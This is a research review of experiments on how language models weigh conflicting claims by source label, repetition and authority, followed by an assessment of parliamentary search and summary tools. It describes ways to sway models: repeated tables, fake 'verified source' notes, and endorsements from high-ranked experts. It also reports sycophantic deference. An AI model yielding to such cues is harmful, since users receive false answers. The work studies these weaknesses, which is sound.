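*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports the experiment that deals most directly with government sources. The researchers needed facts that no model could have learned in training, because a model may otherwise answer from its training instead of the source. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time. They changed numbers by up to 20 per cent and exact dates by up to a year, and used a language model to generate alternatives for details such as a person's profession. One of the researchers checked all the changes by hand.

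The researchers produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts, each with an original and an altered version. When shown the pairs without sources, the models chose the altered version between 49 and 54 per cent of the time, so neither version was more believable in itself.

The researchers also invented four kinds of source:

- government agencies, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights
- newspapers, with common American titles and fictional place names
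- people with ordinary American names
- social media users, such as @GrantedMortal7505.

Real newspapers would have brought in whatever the models had learned about their politics and readers.

Each prompt contained two tables about the same entity that differed in one detail. For example, one table gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The researchers named a source above each table, asked the model when she was born, and told it to reply only with A or B. They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Many models tend to pick whichever table comes first, or whichever comes second, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

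The researchers did not count answers. They read off the probability that the model gave to each letter, and calculated a source preference score:

score = probability of an answer with sources named − probability of the same answer without sources

Suppose the 1986 date comes first and a model gives it a probability of 45 per cent when neither table has a source. When the registry's name appears above that table and a social media user's name above the other, the probability rises to 62 per cent, a score of +17 points. With the tables in the opposite order, it rises from 55 to 68 per cent, a score of +13 points. The model's average preference for the registry on this pair is therefore +15 points. Averaging over all the pairs gives its overall preference for government agencies over social media users.

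The score measures a change in probability, so a source can have a high score even if the model doesn't choose its answer. If naming the registry raises the probability of its date from 20 to 40 per cent, the score is +20, but the model will still choose the other date.

### Government over newspapers over individuals

All 13 models tested by Schuster and colleagues favoured a table with any kind of source over one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals, with people and social media users roughly level. Eleven models ranked both government sources and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models' rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's W of 0.74, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. With a reworded instruction, only nine models ranked both kinds of institution first, but the overall order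 did not change.

All the models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. To check that the models were not just reacting to a big number, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared.

A model can be right to trust a registry over an anonymous account on a date of birth. Suppose the registry gets 98 per cent of birth dates right, the account gets 60 per cent right, and their errors are independent. The registry alone is right in 0.98 × 0.40 = 39.2 per cent of cases, and the account alone in 0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2 per cent. If exactly one of the two dates is correct, it is therefore about 33 times as likely to be the registry's. A well-calibrated model that started at 50 per cent should then move to 97 per cent, a score of +47. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the experiment, favoured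 government agencies over social media users by only 3.4 points on average, which would be far too little for the birth date in this example.

A forced choice between A and B could exaggerate source preference, so the researchers repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". Eight of the 13 models gave this option an average probability of less than 13 per cent, whether or not the tables had sources. For five of them it was below 2 per cent. The Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters used it most when there were no sources, at 59 per cent. Choosing a registry over an anonymous account is defensible, but without sources "Can't be answered" is the only sensible answer, since nothing in the prompt favours either table. The low rates are therefore most worrying for the tables without sources, where they suggest that many of these models would pick a side between conflicting passages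 with no basis for doing so.

A model's answer about which of two sources is more credible does not reliably predict which one it will favour in use. The researchers asked 13 models this question about 15 pairs of source types, which gave 195 comparisons. In 38 of them, the model named one source as more credible but had favoured the other when choosing between tables. A developer who wants to know how a model treats Hansard will have to give it conflicting passages and check which one its output reflects.

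### When a weaker source appears twice

Repetition could reverse models' preference for government sources. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media users in three ways and measured how much the score changed from its value without repetition.

| What the model saw against the government table | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
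| One table that named both users as its sources | 6.2 points |
| One user's table, printed twice | 30.0 points |

The models responded mainly to repeated text. All of them switched to the social media version when its table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user, but they kept to the government version when two users shared a single copy. A careful reader would do almost the opposite, because a second user might have independent knowledge, while a second copy of the same table adds nothing.

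This is a serious weakness for anyone searching legislative records. Boris Johnson's false employment claim appears in them far more often than the correct total, so a search could easily return three copies of the error and one of the correction. The experiment repeated whole tables word for word, and the effect may be weaker when the wording varies. However, Hansard is also often copied word for word.

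Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and to disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases did not restore their original order of preference. The researchers therefore tried further training on one copy of Gemma-3-4B (the student), with a second, fixed copy as the teacher. When a prompt contained one table twice, training pushed the student's probabilities towards those the teacher gave when each table appeared once. A smaller part of the training, with a fifth of the weight, kept the student close to the teacher on prompts without repetition.

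The training used only newspapers and people as sources. The test used government agencies and social media users, along with entities that the student had not seen. The figures, which come from the version published in July 2026, show the combined effect of training and instruction, because the student was also told to consider credibility.

| Conflict | Change in score from repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
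|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9, then 9.55 | 29.6, then 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2, then 7.2 | 3.4, then 9.1 |

In the first row, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2 per cent and the model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference, a good result for such a small model. The researchers admit that deleting duplicates would have worked just as well in their simple setting. But real search results are harder to clean up, and deleting passages without checking their source could remove genuine corroboration.

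This method trains the student to reproduce the teacher's preferences, whether or not they are justified. A model that gave ministers' claims too much weight before this training would probably still do so afterwards, and more consistently.

### Experts, verified sources and documents

A person's rank has a similar effect to an institution's status. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine from four datasets. Each question appeared once by itself and eight times with an added line in which someone endorsed one of the options without giving a reason. For the medical questions, that person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. Each endorsed the right answer once and a wrong answer once.

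Wrong endorsements generally reduced accuracy more when the endorser had a higher rank. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters answered 54 per cent of one set of medical questions correctly without an endorsement. A wrong endorsement from a first-year student lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points, and one from a physician lowered it by 36, to about 19 per cent. After a wrong endorsement from a student or resident, the model also spread its probability more evenly over the options, a sign of doubt. After one from a physician, it concentrated its probability, which means it was more certain even though it was wrong more often.

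The mathematics results are harder to interpret because several models scored close to chance, and for some of them even a wrong endorsement improved the score. Mammen and colleagues also took the answers from the models' probabilities instead of having the models write out their working, which may have put models built for step-by-step reasoning at a disadvantage. The medical results are more convincing because the models could answer more of the questions unaided.

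Newer models still seem to have this problem. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and let them answer in their own words. They then added a note that gave a wrong answer "According to the verified source". The note overturned between 45 and 88 per cent of the answers that had been correct in seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, but not in Gemini-3.1-Pro. They also varied the wording for the five open-weight models, and a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers.

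The word "verified" is especially risky with Hansard because its reporters check the wording, not the facts. A search tool can correctly label a passage as coming from the verified official record, but a model may take that label as support for the member's figures.

Models can give a claim more weight simply because it comes from a document. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen3 families on common-sense and mathematics questions. They added a right or wrong assertion from the user, a document, or both, and estimated how much a correct assertion from each source multiplied the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o-mini on the mathematics questions, a correct assertion from the user multiplied the odds by about 4, and one from a document by about 8.

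Each of the 27 models answered two sets of questions, and the document had more influence than the user in 39 of the 54 results. Post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and answer helpfully, shifted influence from users towards documents. The Llama models relied on users 1.19 times as much as on documents before post-training and 0.85 times as much afterwards. For Qwen3, the ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.84. These shifts are modest, but they show that source preference depends on developers' later choices as well as on the text that models first learn from.

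Most of the models were also bad at telling helpful assertions from harmful ones. When a model's own answer was wrong, it accepted a correct assertion 78 to 90 per cent of the time on average, depending on the dataset and source. When its answer was right, it resisted a wrong assertion only 31 to 41 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues found that training on varied combinations of sources improved this considerably.

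Not every study finds that models favour documents. *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that six widely used models tended to favour the user's claim over a retrieved database, even when the user was wrong. Whether a model favours the document or the user evidently depends on the model, the task and the wording, so developers can't assume that a result for one system holds for another.

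### Reliable sources and sources that sound reliable

These experiments do not establish how much weight the source deserved. Real physicians are usually right about medical questions, so a model that ignored their views would do worse with them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that researchers should judge a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer turned out to be right. The ideal is Bayes' rule, which determines how far a belief should move given the starting confidence and the reliability of the source.

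The experiments tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In one experiment, each model was told what percentage of earlier questions a source had answered correctly, and the models followed the source's wrong suggestions more often as that percentage rose. A reasonable person would do roughly the same, but the result does not show that the models adjusted by the right amount.

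A model that resists a prime minister's false claim is not much use if it also resists the statistics regulator's correction. In another test, half the suggestions were correct and replaced answers the models had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted it 27 per cent of the time and Sonnet 5 98 per cent.

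It is unclear whether developers can reduce a model's deference to users and its deference to sources independently. In three families of open-weight models, Kumar and Chopra found a pattern of internal activity linked to a source's endorsement. Removing it cut agreement with wrong sources by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points and had much less effect on agreement with wrong users. In two smaller models, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 internal weights that supported agreement with users to zero, which also made the models less responsive to credible sources. When they searched separately for the weights behind each behaviour, about a third were the same. The two results are compatible if the mechanisms partly overlap. Either way, testing whether a model flatters its users won't show how it treats an official document.

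Outside the laboratory, nobody tells the model how often a source is right. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when they are given only the source's name. They asked 13 models numerical questions, told them that a real news site had given a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was either correct or a third, half, double or triple the true value. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in how reliable independent raters considered them.

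In nearly 670,000 trials, a site's reliability had almost no effect on how much a model changed its answer. The correlation between the two was 0.03, and the correlation for a site's popularity was 0.07. With the question and the size of the error held constant, the more reliable of two sites changed the answer more 51 or 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Larger and newer models were better at rejecting false figures but no better at distinguishing between sites.

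The models had some information about the sites' reliability but made little use of it. When the researchers asked for reliability ratings, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the independent ones. Asking for the rating before the second answer raised the correlation between reliability and change from about 0.03 to 0.09, which is still very low.

These results fit with those of Shapira and colleagues if models use information about a source's reliability when the prompt describes it but largely fail to when they have to recall it. This would be a problem for legislative records, because they print official titles on every page but don't include how often a particular minister has been right about employment figures.

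*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and required them to choose one. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles. Swapping the names clearly changed which articles the larger models chose, even though the articles stayed the same. An instruction not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

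More specific instructions can work. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price, it chose the cheapest Amazon seller in 70 per cent of cases, up from 48 per cent. Some of the models' preferences were also sensible. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time for papers on health and 19 per cent for papers on computer vision. Judging sources by subject is better than using one fixed ranking, and models should do the same with legislative records, since a department may be reliable on its own spending and unreliable on its own misconduct.

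A source's name seems to matter most when other information is missing. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied 12 models that searched for products, hotels and academic papers. They paired items so that one met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other, and looked at cases where the model selected only one. If the worse item came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the model typically chose the worse item 68 per cent of the time. With the sites reversed, it did so 2 per cent of the time. Supplying the missing details weakened the preference, as did a prompt that warned against filling gaps with assumptions about the site. Attaching the regulator's figures to a Hansard passage might likewise reduce the influence of the speaker's official position on the answer, although nobody has tried this.

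### What the experiments leave open about legislatures

No published experiment seems to have attributed a disputed fact to a parliament or parliamentary committee and measured the effect on a model's answer. Schuster and colleagues invented registries and agencies as their government sources. These bodies collect information, whereas a parliament mostly publishes what other people say. The disputed facts in their experiment were details such as birth dates and the capacity of buildings, which nobody in the fictional world had a reason to lie about. Ministers and committee members often do have a reason to lie, and the disputes over the January 6 report and Xinjiang were partly about what people intended, which registries don't record.

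The experiments also tested only models from 2024 and early 2025 with at most 72 billion parameters, and the models had to answer with a single letter. The later experiments with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 make it likely that newer models still respond to a source's apparent authority, but those experiments did not use government sources either. The safest inference is that many models will give extra weight to a claim with an official label. How much extra weight they would give to Hansard is unknown, and whether it would be too much depends on the claim.

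The nearest test with named politicians found a different result. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) took 1,075 X posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties and removed the names. They had one open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, play 791 imaginary people and react to each post, shown both without an author and under each leader's name, regardless of who wrote it. On a scale from −1 (rejection) to +1 (support), naming Pedro Sánchez or Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered support by 0.10 compared with naming no author, and naming Santiago Abascal lowered it by 0.19.

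Sánchez was Spain's prime minister, so high office did not protect him. But the experiment measured whether an imaginary voter would support a message, not whether the model believed a factual claim, and the voters' politics affected the results. The result is still a reason not to assume that a model will treat a minister as it would a civil registry.

A model's assessment of a statement can also depend on what it expects the speaker to say. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a case in which a statement supporting Taiwan's independence received 85 per cent agreement when no author was named and none when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to agree with the Chinese government. The case comes from a larger experiment in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*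 (2025), in which four models made 192,000 assessments of texts under various author labels.

Agreeing with a political opinion is different from believing a factual claim, but the habit of marking down statements that are out of character for their source would do harm if it carried over to facts. Nigel Adams's admissions about Xinjiang were good evidence because they were out of character for a trade-minded government, so a model would be wrong to trust them less for that reason.

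Other research uses political or parliamentary text without showing whether models favour official sources. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) includes a prompt that gives the speaker's name next to the claim, but this would measure source preference only if the same claims also appeared under other names. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) labels how far speakers present something as fact, which its introduction distinguishes from whether it is true. It also found that standard GPT models were rather poor at identifying claims worth checking.

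Legislative records usually name both the institution that published the document and the person who made the claim, and none of these experiments covers that case. The false allegations against KPMG came from a group of academics but appeared on the Parliament of Australia's website. A model might give the allegations the weight of a government source, the weight of a few individuals, or something in between. To find out, researchers would need to present the same allegation once under the parliament's name, once under the academics' names and once under both.

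## Tools that search and summarise parliamentary debates

A model can weigh the person who made a claim separately from the parliament that published it only if the search software keeps the speaker's name with the passage. Several teams have built software that does this for parliamentary debates. They have worked on quoting members exactly, representing every party and crediting each argument to the right speaker, but they mostly leave readers to check whether the members were right.

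### How ParliamentRAG chooses passages

*Who Speaks Matters* (Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari, 2026) describes ParliamentRAG, a public website that answers questions about debates in Italy's Chamber of Deputies. It uses retrieval-augmented generation to summarise the position of each of the chamber's ten parliamentary groups, which roughly correspond to parties. Its designers wanted it to avoid giving the most space to the deputies who talk most, treating a passing remark like a specialist's contribution, or misattributing quotations.

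The collection starts in October 2022 and held 40,416 speeches when the system was tested in February 2026. The software divides these into 151,073 passages and records exactly where each one begins and ends in the official transcript. It also stores each deputy's groups and committees, with dates, and links deputies to the 27,576 legislative acts they have signed.

ParliamentRAG runs two searches at once. One compares the meaning of the question with that of each passage. The other looks for acts on the topic, identifies the deputies who signed them, and retrieves those deputies' speeches. The second search is useful because text alone doesn't show whether a deputy who mentions prisons has worked on them. A signature can also be weak evidence of work, since the acts average nearly four co-signatories each. If the question falls within a committee's remit, the system also favours speeches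 by that committee's members.

The software then ranks the passages with a formula:

score = 0.35 × relevance + 0.25 × salience + 0.20 × coverage + 0.15 × diversity + 0.05 × authority

Relevance is how well the passage fits the question. Salience is higher for political content than for procedural language, such as the announcement of a vote. Coverage and diversity spread the results across groups and speakers. Authority is an estimate of the speaker's expertise on the subject of the question, and is itself a weighted sum:

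| Part of the authority score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Committee membership | 0.25 |
| Speeches on the subject | 0.25 |
| Signed acts on the subject | 0.20 |
| Profession | 0.15 |
| Education | 0.10 |
| Institutional role | 0.05 |

Recent speeches and acts count for more than older ones, and anything a deputy did before changing groups doesn't count. Tritella and colleagues chose all these weights by judgement and did not test alternatives.

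The ranking gives authority the smallest weight, 0.05, because deputies from small groups are less likely to hold senior positions, even if they have said something important in the debate. Authority can therefore hardly change the order. A deputy with the highest possible authority gains 0.05 over a deputy with none, and a difference of 0.15 in relevance is enough to cancel that.

Authority matters much more at the next step, when the system chooses one deputy from each group as its expert. Suppose the results include two deputies from the same group. The first has a passage with a relevance of 0.9 and an authority score of 0.6, and the second has a passage with a relevance of 0.5 and an authority score of 0.7. If they are otherwise equal, the first deputy's passage ranks well above the second's. But the system chooses the second deputy as the expert because only authority counts at this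 step, and that deputy becomes the main voice for the group's position. If the group is split, the reader may get only one side.

Expertise is also different from reliability. A lawyer on the justice committee probably knows more about the courts than most deputies, but may also have more reason to defend a reform he or she helped write. The authority score does not reflect how often a deputy's past claims turned out to be true.

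### Exact quotations

The language model then writes a section for each group, or a statement that it has no evidence for that group, and joins the sections into one answer. To quote a deputy, it inserts a placeholder with the position of the words in the transcript. Ordinary software then replaces the placeholder with the original text, so the model can't change the quoted words.

An earlier British tool shows why this is an improvement. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) built ParliAI to email its staff whatever politicians said about it in any of the UK's parliamentary chambers. According to ONS Data Science Campus' *ParliAI*, the software picked out contributions that contained "ONS" or the office's full name, then prompted a language model to "extract ONLY sentences verbatim". A model may not follow such an instruction. The developers were still working on a check that the output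 matched the original word for word, but a check only finds mistakes after the model has made them. The developers sensibly told recipients not to quote the reports in briefings.

Tritella and colleagues compared ParliamentRAG with Google's NotebookLM, a general tool that answers questions from documents the user supplies. They asked 17 Italians interested in politics to suggest topics, chose 15 of the 51 suggestions, and asked both systems for the groups' positions on each. Six experts (parliamentary journalists, parliamentary staff and policy analysts) rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Only two experts completed all 15 topics, and the six gave 67 paired ratings in total.

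| Measure | ParliamentRAG | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|
| Share of quotations that match the transcript exactly | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Share of groups with at least one quotation | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Share of groups with their own section | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Experts' rating of answer quality, out of 5 | 4.04 | 4.30 |
| Experts' rating of clarity | 4.27 | 4.51 |
| Experts' rating of source relevance | 4.07 | 3.84 |
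| Experts' rating of source coverage | 4.64 | 4.39 |
| Experts' overall satisfaction | 4.24 | 4.27 |

The experts preferred NotebookLM's answer quality in 45 per cent of the comparisons and ParliamentRAG's in 30 per cent. On source coverage they preferred ParliamentRAG in 25 per cent and NotebookLM in 5 per cent, and the rest were ties. None of the differences in the experts' ratings was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

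The difference in quotations is the most important result, and it should hold on other topics because it follows from the design. A journalist who used NotebookLM would have to check every quotation, because about one in twenty did not match the transcript. However, the measure counts any mismatch as one failure, whether it is a changed word or an invented sentence.

The difference in group coverage, 0.97 against 0.95, is tiny. With ten groups and 15 topics, it amounts to about three of 150 chances to quote a group. ParliamentRAG can still miss a group if its search finds no passage from that group's members.

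The test favoured each system in a different way. NotebookLM used Gemini 3, a much newer model than ParliamentRAG's GPT-4o, which may explain its better prose. For each topic, NotebookLM received about 150 relevant passages chosen by ParliamentRAG's search, plus 150 from related topics as distractions, so it did not have to search the whole collection. The comparison therefore shows little about which system would find better evidence by itself. Tritella and colleagues also didn't test ParliamentRAG with parts switched off, so it is not known how much the authority score contributes.

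### True quotations of false claims

An exact quotation can still contain a false claim. A version of ParliamentRAG for the House of Commons would exactly reproduce Boris Johnson's claim about 420,000 more people in work and score 1.00 for doing so.

The guarantee also covers only the words inside the quotation marks. The model writes the sentences around them and could misdescribe what a deputy meant. It could also start a quotation too late. If a deputy says, "It is simply untrue that this bill will close hospitals," quoting only the last five words would reproduce them exactly but reverse the deputy's meaning.

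Tritella and colleagues rejected methods that estimate how reliable a source is, arguing that these methods assume one correct answer, whereas in a parliamentary debate "multiple legitimate viewpoints coexist". This is reasonable for the questions they tested. Whether a government should spend more on schools is a matter of opinion, and a public website that ranked parties by how correct their positions were would soon lose the trust of many users.

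Members of parliament support their opinions with factual claims, which can be wrong. If a deputy misstates how much the government already spends on schools and a deputy from another group corrects the figure, a summary organised by group presents the error and the correction as two parties' positions. Readers can't tell which figure to believe, even though a budget document might quickly settle the question.

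### Parlex

British civil servants have a similar tool called Parlex, which the government's Incubator for AI built. According to *Parlex*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in December 2025, officials use the tool to prepare ministers for debates, study opinion on a bill and find quotations for communications. It searches by meaning, ranks the results by relevance and links each one to the original. If the user asks for a summary, GPT-4o writes one that cites those results.

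The record describes Parlex as covering Hansard, written questions, legislation and case law, but its list of data sources includes only Hansard from 2020, written questions and answers from 2014, and details of members. Parlex would therefore not find the March 2016 debate in which Alun Cairns made the claim he later corrected, and an official who didn't know about the cut-off might conclude that he had never made it.

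DSIT is open about several risks and gives a safeguard for each.

| Stated risk | Stated safeguard |
|---|---|
| The search misses relevant material or returns irrelevant material. | Test searches and feedback from users |
| A summary is inaccurate or leaves out crucial context. | Labels on AI text, links to sources and regular quality checks |
| The data are out of date. | Daily updates that also look for missed items |
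| The data contain errors from collection. | Comparison between sources, error logs and manual review |
| Users misread results or summaries. | Clear sources, a visible difference between original and AI text, and guidance |

Parlex puts a pink border around everything the model writes. Its "about" page tells users never to treat a summary as a definitive source and to check it against the original speeches. The page also warns that Parlex may miss tone and wider political context.

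Officials can catch misquotations and misattributions by following the links, but this will not show them speeches that the summary left out. Reading the full list of results would help, although the summary is meant to save them from doing that.

The listed risks do not include false statements by members. DSIT counts only faults in collecting the text as errors in the data, so a wrong figure that Parlex copies accurately does not count. According to the record, Parlex's developers do not "editorialise" the data. That is right for a search tool, since officials need to know what members said. But officials also use Parlex to brief ministers and find quotations, so one minister could repeat a false claim from another's speech. Hansard's link to a correction might prevent this if Parlex kept it. However, the link may appear months after the debate, and DSIT does not say how far back the daily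 updates go.

DSIT gave no results for the accuracy of Parlex's summaries because its evaluation was still under way. About 400 civil servants had registered for the pilot at that point. *Building better government*, a later page from the Incubator for AI, reports over 700 active users and says that the Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister's office received the tool in November 2025. The incubator has also released software that lets other language models search Hansard, so they can now use the same records without Parlex's limits and warnings.

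The government's descriptions of Parlex need the same care as any other official claim. The transparency record states that the tool "reduces research time from hours to minutes". *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis*, another government page, reports a similar saving from interviews with three users. They took one to three minutes to research a member with Parlex and estimated that it would have taken 30 to 60 minutes without it. The saving may well be real, but three people's estimates are weak evidence, and a summary that quoted only the transparency record would leave that out.

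The forecasting page also promotes Parlex as a way to see how Parliament might react to a new policy. Parallel Parliament's *Government* (2025) records that when an MP asked what data had trained the tool to forecast reactions, the minister Ian Murray answered that it was a search and analysis tool and involved no new forecasting system. Both descriptions can be true, because officials can make their own forecasts from old speeches. But a model that retrieved only one would give a misleading answer about what Parlex does.

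### Which speakers a summary leaves out

The risk DSIT raises, that a summary omits crucial context, is hard to measure because the usual scores compare a summary with the whole debate and largely ignore who said what. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) shows this with an imaginary debate in which John supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo wants pastries. The paper scores four summaries with BERTScore, which measures how closely two texts match in meaning, first against the whole debate and then speaker by speaker.

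| Summary | Score against the whole debate | Score speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

In one example, the ordinary score ranks a summary that swaps two speakers' opinions above an accurate paraphrase. The speaker-by-speaker method ranks the paraphrase slightly higher. It uses a second model to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, then compares the reconstruction with the original speech. If the summary omits a speaker or credits their argument to someone else, the reconstruction will be empty or wrong. Three people checked the second model's work for 30 speakers and judged 96 per cent of it accurate.

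Cunningham and colleagues applied this to 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006, a period for which official English translations exist. They had five models use four methods to summarise each debate, once from the translation and once from the original languages, producing 2,000 summaries.

The order of speeches had the largest effect. Models tended to represent the first speakers best and those in the middle worst. Two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, instead represented the last speakers best and left out many in the middle. Telling a model to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not significantly change this pattern.

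Summarising in stages did help. In the more thorough version, the model first summarised each speech under set headings, including the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals. It then combined the entries under each heading and wrote the final summary from those. The study's regression coefficients imply the following average scores for speakers at three points in a debate, where 1 is a perfect match.

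| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, one step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, in stages | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4, one step | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, in stages | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The staged method represents middle speakers better, but it makes representation more equal partly by representing other speakers less well. With Claude Sonnet 4, the first speaker's score falls by almost as much as the middle speaker's rises. Choosing a better model matters more than the method here, since GPT-5's one-step summaries represent the middle speaker better than the staged summaries from either of the other two models.

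Speakers of languages other than English also did worse, though speaking order had a larger effect. The researchers were surprised that this remained true when the models worked from the official English translations. Those translations may have lost some meaning, because the parliament often translated speeches into a third language before English. The scoring may also be partly responsible, since it compares an English reconstruction with a speech in, say, Estonian, and such comparisons are less reliable for languages with little text online.

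Most of the models also represented left-of-centre parties more fully than others, mainly because they left out more of what the other parties' speakers said, rather than inventing or distorting their views. With Phi-4, this difference appeared only in the staged summaries, because the one-step summaries left out too many speakers from every party. The analysis allowed for when members spoke but not for the length or style of their speeches, so political bias in the models is a likely explanation but not the only one.

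These omissions affect how a reader judges a contested claim. Ministers often open debates, and members who dispute their figures speak later. A summary that represents the opening speech well but omits the middle of the debate could make a disputed figure look unchallenged.

### Whether a summary keeps both sides of an argument

A summary can mention every speaker and still misrepresent how much opposition a proposal met. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, propose a way to test for this. They treat each numbered paragraph of a draft resolution as a proposal and use a model to find the arguments that support or attack it. They do this for both the debate and the summary, then compare the results.

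Each proposal starts with a strength of 0.5 and each argument with a strength of 0.2. Two arguments on the same side combine to give 0.2 + 0.2 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.36, and a third raises this to 0.488. The stronger side then moves the proposal up or down. Suppose two speakers support a proposal, three attack it, and nobody responds to any of them:

strength in the debate = 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.488 − 0.36) = 0.436

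If the summary keeps both supporters but only one of the critics, the proposal ends up on the other side of the midpoint:

strength in the summary = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.2) = 0.58

In a real debate, members also attack and support each other's arguments, which changes the strength of those arguments first.

The researchers collected 511 arguments from three European Parliament debates held between 2006 and 2008, and reported scores for two of the debates. One score is the share of proposals whose strength stays on the same side of 0.5 in the summary. Another is the share whose strength changes by no more than 0.1.

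| Summary | Same side of 0.5 | Within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First debate, Claude Sonnet | 26% | 52% |
| First debate, Claude Haiku | 19% | 30% |
| Second debate, Claude Sonnet | 53% | 40% |
| Second debate, Claude Haiku | 47% | 0% |

BERTScore rated all four summaries between 0.82 and 0.84, so it would have given no warning.

One proposal in the second debate called for the EU to continue its programme of improving regulation. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, which means slightly more opposition than support. It was 0.54 in the summary by Claude Sonnet and 0.89, which means near-consensus in favour, in the one by the smaller Claude Haiku. The Haiku summary kept only one argument against the proposal.

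The first column of the table looks worse than it should. It counts a move from 0.47 to 0.54 as a failure, the same as a move from 0.47 to 0.89, although a reader would hardly notice the smaller change. The formula also pushes long debates towards 0.5. Forty separate arguments for a proposal and twenty against give a strength of about 0.51, whereas two for and one against give 0.58. A short summary can therefore score as more one-sided than the debate even if it keeps the proportions exactly.

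Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that sorted the arguments, also made mistakes. It correctly labelled 68 per cent of test pairs as support, attack or neither. The task is hard even for people, as two human experts agreed on only about 77 per cent. Some of the model's choices in the regulation example are doubtful. For instance, it counted a speaker's remark that isolation is not an option for Europe as support for the regulation programme. The method is a promising test for summaries, but with only two debates scored, it is too early to rely on its exact figures.

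Cunningham and colleagues' method gives every argument the same starting strength, whether or not it is true. A summary that left out an argument because someone had disproved it would lose marks. That is fair if the aim is to report the debate, but a high score doesn't mean the arguments in the summary are sound.

### Which errors each tool catches

The two tools and the two tests deal with different errors.

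| | Misquotation | Omission | Lost attribution | Falsehood in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParliamentRAG | Prevented | Reduced for groups, but not for members within a group | Prevented for quotations, possible in paraphrase | Not caught |
| Parlex | Visible to a user who opens the link | Hard for a user to notice | Visible to a user who opens the link | Not caught |
| Speaker-by-speaker test | Caught only if the meaning changes | Caught for speakers | Caught | Not caught |
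| Argument test | Caught only if the balance of argument changes | Caught for arguments about a proposal | Not caught | Not caught |

The argument test does not detect lost attribution because it records the arguments but not who made them. If a summary swapped two speakers' names and changed nothing else, every score would stay the same. Developers of summary tools would therefore do well to use both tests and copy quotations by position, as ParliamentRAG does.

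Even a tool that did all of this would repeat Johnson's employment claim, along with his name, the opposition's arguments and a link to the correct column of Hansard. These accurate details might make the figure more convincing, since many models, like many people, give more weight to a claim with an official source.

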